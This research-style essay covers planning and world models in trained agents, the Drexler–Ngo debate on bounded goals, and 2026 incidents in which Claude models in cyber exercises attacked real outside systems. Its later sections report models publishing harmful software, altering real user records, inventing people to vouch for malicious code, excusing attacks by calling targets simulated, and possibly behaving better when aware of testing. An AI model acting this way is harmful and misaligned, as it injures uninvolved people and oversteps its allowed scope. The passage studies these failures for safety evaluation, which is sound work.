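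Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the weights of a similar network. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. They identified 59 as path channels, in which a high number on a square means a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 random path channels, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

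The network builds a plan by marking squares next to boxes and targets, then extending each path one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, which allows an alternative to form. If two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The weights that extend the paths encode where a push will move a box, so they are part of a world model that the network learned in training. Making those weights 1.4 times larger enabled the network to solve a level on a 40×40 board, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

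Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory. The evidence that it searches is very strong, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to a value function, with positive values spreading from the targets. But they found no separate part that scores complete plans, and much of the objective may be implicit in paths starting at targets.

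The learned objective also differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step. The path channels do not represent path length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one connects the box to the target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer route. The difference is harmless in ordinary puzzles, but it shows that a network can satisfy a reward without representing all of it.

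### Moving a target inside a maze network

Researchers have also changed where a network goes by editing its representation of a target. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

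Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's location. In one of these channels, they raised a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, at the position corresponding to another part of the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner, and editing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent more effectively than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

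This is causal evidence that the network's target is partly separate from its skill at getting through mazes, since the network applied the same skill to a new target without retraining. It isn't evidence of planning, because a network could turn a target's position into a direction of movement without predicting where any series of moves would lead. In about 5,000 mazes, the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go there, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps required. Straight-line distance should make no difference to a planner that compared routes by their number of steps.

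Planning in Sokoban networks is weak evidence that walking or grasping policies contain planners, because Sokoban is unusually suited to planning. The whole board is visible, every move has a predictable effect, and mistakes can be permanent. The grids inside a DRC network also match the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

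Ngo and colleagues also cite examples closer to robotics, including representations that help navigation agents plan routes and networks in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the results of actions as a by-product of training. For a walking robot, a test like that of Bush and colleagues would be to find activity that predicts a foothold several steps ahead, edit it, and check whether the foot lands in the new place. Running the same edit in simulation and on hardware would show whether the plan had transferred along with the gait.

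### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Two theorems suggest that a sufficiently capable agent has to learn a model of its environment, whatever its design. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an input. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with

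|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle sequences of 51 subgoals, and about 0.03 if it can handle 501.

The proof uses a series of bets to infer the probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a gripper picks up a slippery part 70% of the time. For different values of k, the experimenter gives the robot the goal of either pressing the left button and then succeeding in at most k of the next 100 attempts, or pressing the right button and then succeeding in more than k. A competent robot presses the right button when k is low and the left button when k is high. It switches at around k = 70, so the experimenter can infer the 70% without looking inside the network.

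The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities, and a way to get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. The goals must still concern the real states of the environment, because an agent whose goals concern only observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

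Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about these probabilities. They note that their main theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* gives a method for reconstructing a causal model, based on a related theorem about agents that adapt to changes in the environment instead of new goals. The theorem requires the agent to do nearly as well as possible after every change in a large set, including changes to each variable that affects its utility and random mixtures of those changes. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, so it excludes robot control, although Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended.

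### Why the theorems don't identify goals

Neither theorem recovers the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Because their method requires the goal as an input, it would be circular to use the extracted world model to find out what the agent is trying to do.

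The assumption of competence is also a problem. A robot arm that picks up the ketchup whatever object the instruction names fails at most of the goals it receives, so its δ is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about its world model, even if its grasping is excellent. An agent that satisfies the assumption would pursue any goal in a huge set on request, which is little evidence that it has a particular goal of its own.

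Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function that depends on the modeled variables. A robot that stacks blocks and a robot that knocks them over could share the same model.

### How close do sim-to-real tests come?

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires near-optimal decisions after changes to every relevant variable. Domain randomization makes somewhat similar changes, but only to the quantities engineers think of, and over limited ranges. Hardware trials usually test a handful of these changes and compare the robot with a success criterion, not with the best possible policy. The probes of the cube hand's memory detected the cube's size much better than its mass, which suggests that a policy can transfer while learning only what its task requires.

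Sim-to-real trials are even further from the conditions of the theorem about goals. A walking policy may accept many speeds, but nobody asks it to choose between two long sequences of outcomes. The cube hand worked through up to 50 subgoals in a row, but a separate program issued them one at a time, so the policy never had to compare sequences. Real robots also wear out, which changes the probabilities that the theorem treats as fixed.

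Richens and colleagues mention a variant that may suit simulation-trained robots better. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, true or not, the same procedure recovers the world model it believes in. For a policy with frozen weights, that could be a model of the simulator. An experimenter could offer the robot the bets about the slippery part and compare the point where it switches bets to the real and simulated success rates. A match with the simulated rate would show that the robot still relied on the simulator's physics, even if it stacked real blocks successfully.

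## Does training in simulation keep a system's goals inside the simulation?

A robot that stacked real blocks while still relying on its simulator's physics would have carried a belief out of the simulator. Whether its goals would also carry over is less clear, and there are two opposing arguments. One is that a system trained on simulated tasks acquires objectives only about those tasks, so it has no interest in the wider world. The other is that skills learned in simulation work in reality, so goals learned there will extend to reality too.

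### A debate about AI services

The best sources for both arguments come from a 2019 debate. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with far-reaching goals. It could be a collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, and together could do anything a general agent could. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that the most powerful systems would stay bounded. Neither argues from sim-to-real transfer, so both arguments are partly reconstructions.

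The first argument goes as follows:

1. Training in a simulator rewards only what happens in the simulated task.
2. Any objective the system acquires therefore concerns only that task.
3. A system with such an objective gains nothing from effects elsewhere.
4. It therefore has no reason to act on the wider world.

The first premise is true of most simulators by construction. The second premise is a reconstruction, and Drexler supports only a weaker claim, that learning human-like skills need not bring human-like goals. People's life goals don't simply emerge from learning many bounded tasks, and Drexler suspects that anyone who expects them to emerge in AI is tacitly assuming a biological history of evolution under competition. But a system without life goals could still have an objective that differs from its task, like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

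Drexler is a much better source for the third premise. If an objective is bounded in space, time and scope, remote and long-term effects add no value, so the system doesn't aim for them. The conclusion also requires a further condition, which Drexler states but the short version of the argument leaves out.

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Skills learned in simulation work in reality.
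2. Agents trained in rich simulated worlds acquire open-ended goals.
3. Whatever carries the skills across carries the goals too.
4. Their goals will therefore reach into reality.

The robot trials support the first premise, and Ngo says something close to the second. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they pursue open-ended goals, having learned by interacting fairly freely with the world. Many researchers expect to build superhuman AI in a similar way, by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Ngo argues that such agents would not be bounded as Drexler predicts, even if people used them as services.

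The third premise is entirely a reconstruction and is the weakest of the four. The cube-turning robot hand kept its skill on real hardware while a separate program supplied its goals, so skills can transfer out of simulation without goals transferring too.

Both authors' reasoning depends on how open-ended the training is, not on whether the training world is simulated. Ngo's example of open-ended learning is humanity, which learned in the real world. Training in simulation can also be open-ended if it rewards exploration over months, and real-world training can be as narrow as a factory cell that rewards only putting a lid on a jar.

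Their disagreement is therefore mostly about which systems people will build. Ngo accepts that many services can be trained to be bounded and to have goals limited to the current episode, but doubts that this would work for an overseer that assigns work to the other services and may need to carry out plans of any length. Drexler thinks that even if open-ended learning produced a troublesome agent, developers could use it to build compact systems with its skills but not its goals. But he grants that systems that act flexibly and adaptively in the world pose risks that a theorem prover doesn't.

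### Bounded tasks, objectives and effects

"Bounded" can describe a task, an objective or a system's effects. A task is bounded if it has a definite end and limits on place, time and resources. An objective is bounded if only outcomes within such limits count toward it. Effects are bounded if everything the system changes is within those limits.

A bounded task doesn't guarantee a bounded objective, because a system can learn something other than what its designers had in mind. And a bounded objective doesn't guarantee bounded effects. Suppose a system ranks its plans by

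U = P(task done) − μh

where h is the harm a plan does outside the task and μ is the weight the system gives to that harm. One plan stays inside the limits, does no outside harm and works 10% of the time. Another goes outside them, works 12% of the time and does one unit of harm. The system prefers the second plan whenever μ is below 0.02.

A system with no stake in the wider world has μ = 0, so it takes the second plan. It doesn't value anything there for its own sake, which removes one reason to interfere with outside things, but it also has no reason to leave them alone when they are useful.

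Drexler argues that optimization tends to reduce unwanted effects when the objective is bounded and the system's score also includes costs for resources used and for unintended effects that matter to people. In the formula, this means μ is well above zero. Drexler considers these conditions natural for AI services, but training on a simulated task doesn't automatically meet them. If nothing outside the task exists in the simulator, no plan can cause harm outside the task there, so nothing in training sets μ.

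Drexler also argues that limits on ability can bound a system's effects. Optimizing a system for one task tends to strip out its other abilities, because keeping unused abilities takes money and computing power. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation program will never plan a route for a vehicle. Well-optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is convincing for narrow systems but much weaker for a general-purpose model whose developers want it to write software, use websites and work alone for hours, because few abilities are irrelevant to that work.

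### Why a reactive robot policy supports neither argument

A walking or grasping policy is a poor test of either argument, even though it has moved from simulation to reality, because it has no way to base its behavior on the distinction between them.

A policy trained purely in simulation never runs on hardware during training, so training can't reward it for doing one thing in simulation and another on hardware. Domain randomization also varies many of the cues that might distinguish the two, which trains the policy to ignore the difference. Inferring the cube's size was useful for controlling the cube hand, but whether the cube was simulated never affected what the hand had to do.

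When engineers retrain a policy on real episodes, its training covers both simulation and reality, and the network might learn to tell them apart. But if the same result earns the same reward in both settings, training only reinforces using this information to adjust the policy's movements.

When a robot arm on a workbench does nothing except stack blocks, its effects are limited mainly by its abilities. It has a few joints, a camera and no other way to affect anything, so its behavior doesn't support the view that simulation confined its goals. Drexler makes the general point that developers can limit a system at its boundaries, because information missing from its inputs in both training and use will also be missing from its outputs.

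The robot arm doesn't support the view that a system's goals extend beyond the simulation either. Engineers connected the policy's outputs to real motors and could reconnect them to simulated ones, and the policy has no preference between them.

### Models that acted outside an exercise

Language models that work as agents can write that a system is real or simulated, reason about what follows, and choose their next step accordingly. In 2026, several of them got the distinction wrong on live systems.

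Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents with the company's Claude models. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve secret data (the "flag") from a fictional organization's computers. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

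Anthropic's researchers restarted three of the four models from points in the original records, with the evidence edited, to find out why they behaved as they did. They did not do this for the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | What it stated about the outside systems | What it did to them | What worked best in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database | An unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet |
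| Internal research model | They belonged to a sealed replica of the internet | Broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped on recognizing a real company | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered a real company's user records | A clear notice that access was prohibited |
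| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Entered an outside machine and read personal information | Not tested |

### What were the models trying to do?

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with other agents. The models kept looking for the flag. Mythos 5 put software on the real internet, but its apparent goal, getting a simulated user to install it, lay entirely inside the exercise.

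This is a counterexample to the last step of the first argument. The task was bounded, and apparently the objective was too, but the effects reached companies unconnected to the exercise.

The incidents don't show that the second argument is right either. It was supposed to show that simulation-trained systems will have goals about the real world, and retrieving a flag in an exercise is a poor example of such a goal. Its conclusion does sound right if "reach into reality" refers to effects. The goal also came from the instructions, much as a walking robot gets its speed from an operator. Training contributed the models' persistence in pursuing the goal and their weak restraint when they might harm others.

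The clearest evidence that this persistence was the problem comes from the internal research model, whose assigned target had shut down partway through the task. In one replay experiment, Anthropic's researchers told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. They restarted it near the point where it found the target gone, and it gave up within four turns every time. A model that wanted access to outside systems for its own sake would have had no reason to take the offer. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times before the session ended.

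As with the robots, several goals could explain the long search for the flag, such as retrieving the flag, satisfying whoever grades the exercise, or finishing whatever the instructions ask. The replays don't show which goal the system has, but they are evidence against one that requires real victims.

### Did they believe it was a simulation?

Anthropic first said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation as too strong, because it relied on what the models had said they believed.

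When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could recognize the signs, but it mostly explained them away or ignored the question of whether the systems were real.

It also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as it went on. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked it about this. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, although little of the new evidence in between favored a simulation.

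The formula from earlier helps to show what a replay can test. If p is the probability that the outside systems are real and b is the gain in the chance of finishing the task, the system goes ahead when

b > pμh

A model that assigns a low probability (p) to its environment being real and a model that gives little weight (μ) to harm will both go ahead. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change p. Anthropic's researchers did this by adding signs that the systems were real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model stated that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with these signs, up from about 11% without them. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the signs.

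That result fits a low μ better than a sincere belief in the simulation, but another set of replays complicates that reading. When the evidence included a line stating outright that the system was live and not a replica, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model with no concern for outside harm would have carried on. Mythos 5 may have given harm some weight but required near-certainty before acting on it, or it may have followed a learned rule against attacking systems openly identified as real. The probabilities it stated may also have had little to do with what drove its choices.

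Correctly believing that its target was real did not stop Opus 4.7 from acting against it. In its reasoning, the model described the target as a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a record showing that the company had been in business for many years made almost no difference. The model acted against the target in 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read and changed nothing. A firm prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. This model's behavior depended on whether it believed it had permission, so an experiment that varied only realism would have missed the relevant belief.

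### What simulated training may have contributed

Anthropic could not identify a single cause, but training in simulation may have contributed. Many of the environments in which Claude models train are simulated, which may have biased the models toward concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior by saying, correctly, that the website or application was only simulated.

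A language model trained in simulation can learn that its world is probably fake and that actions which would be unacceptable elsewhere are acceptable there. This is almost the reverse of what domain randomization teaches a robot policy. If the model then mistakes a real situation for a simulated one, its training has made it less careful in reality without giving it any goal about reality.

The evidence for this account is only suggestive. The rate of such episodes fell during Mythos 5's training, so the environments don't seem to have rewarded the habit consistently. Training can also discourage the habit. Anthropic has environments in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these environments out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls the omission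 a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more such environments averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The additional training was presumably simulated too, which is another reason to doubt that simulation itself determines how a system treats the outside world.

### Why the effects were real

The effects depended on an open network connection, which was part of neither the goal nor the belief. If the exercise had been isolated as intended, Mythos 5 could have written the same reasoning and attempted the same steps without affecting anyone. Anthropic says this too, but maintains that a model should behave well even when the isolation fails.

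The open connection gave the models' actions real effects, as real motors did for the robot arm. Unlike the robot arm, the models received evidence of the change, could interpret it, and could have acted differently. Their failure to respond is therefore informative about them in a way that the robot arm's is not.

### Inferring goals from tests

If a model's behavior depends on whether it judges a situation to be simulated, a test of its goals is also a test of that judgment. Write S for the model judging the situation simulated and R for judging it real. Then

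P(harm) = P(S) · P(harm | S) + P(R) · P(harm | R)

A model might act harmfully half the time when it judges a situation simulated and never when it judges it real. If it recognizes 60% of tests as simulated, it will act harmfully in 30% of them. That result alone doesn't determine how often it will act harmfully in real use. The rate would be 1% if the model mistook reality for a simulation 2% of the time, but 30% if it did so 60% of the time.

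Anthropic tried to reproduce the incidents in simulated exercises whose only solution lay out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while its successors did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 said the whole environment was simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but said the people were bots or actors. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems.

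A separate incident shows why it would be a mistake to discount bad behavior that follows a remark about being in a simulation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Mythos 5 on an exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented people to vouch for it.

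The institute's researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work so far to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and the rate of attacks did not fall. None of the model's incorrect arguments concluded that a target was real.

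Mistakes that always favor continuing are hard to explain as honest confusion. They suggest that the judgment "this is simulated" sometimes results from the model's drive to finish the task. In that case, S in the formula isn't an independent fact about the situation, and sorting runs by the model's descriptions of them will make its behavior look more excusable than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

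Timing seems to matter as well. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers edited the model's notes before the attack began, to warn that its actions could harm real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, or 5% with explicit evidence that the developers were real. The drop to 13% is hard to reconcile with the institute's finding that similar edits made no difference, unless the wording or timing of the warning explains it. Anthropic had found a similar effect in the earlier incidents, where a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

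A better experiment sets the model's judgment directly instead of waiting for the model to reach one. Anthropic's researchers did this with the internal research model by inserting a sentence into its reasoning at the point where it had originally recognized a real company and stopped. The model backed off in every replay when the sentence asserted that the situation was real, in 14% of replays when the sentence was neutral, and in none when it asserted that the situation was a simulation. The judgment clearly affected the behavior for that model, whatever had originally produced that judgment. But a model might respond differently to an inserted sentence than to a conclusion it reached itself.

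The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since a model may behave better because it recognizes a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Either explanation fits the good test results, but only improved training gives a reason to expect the improvement to last when the model believes its situation is real.
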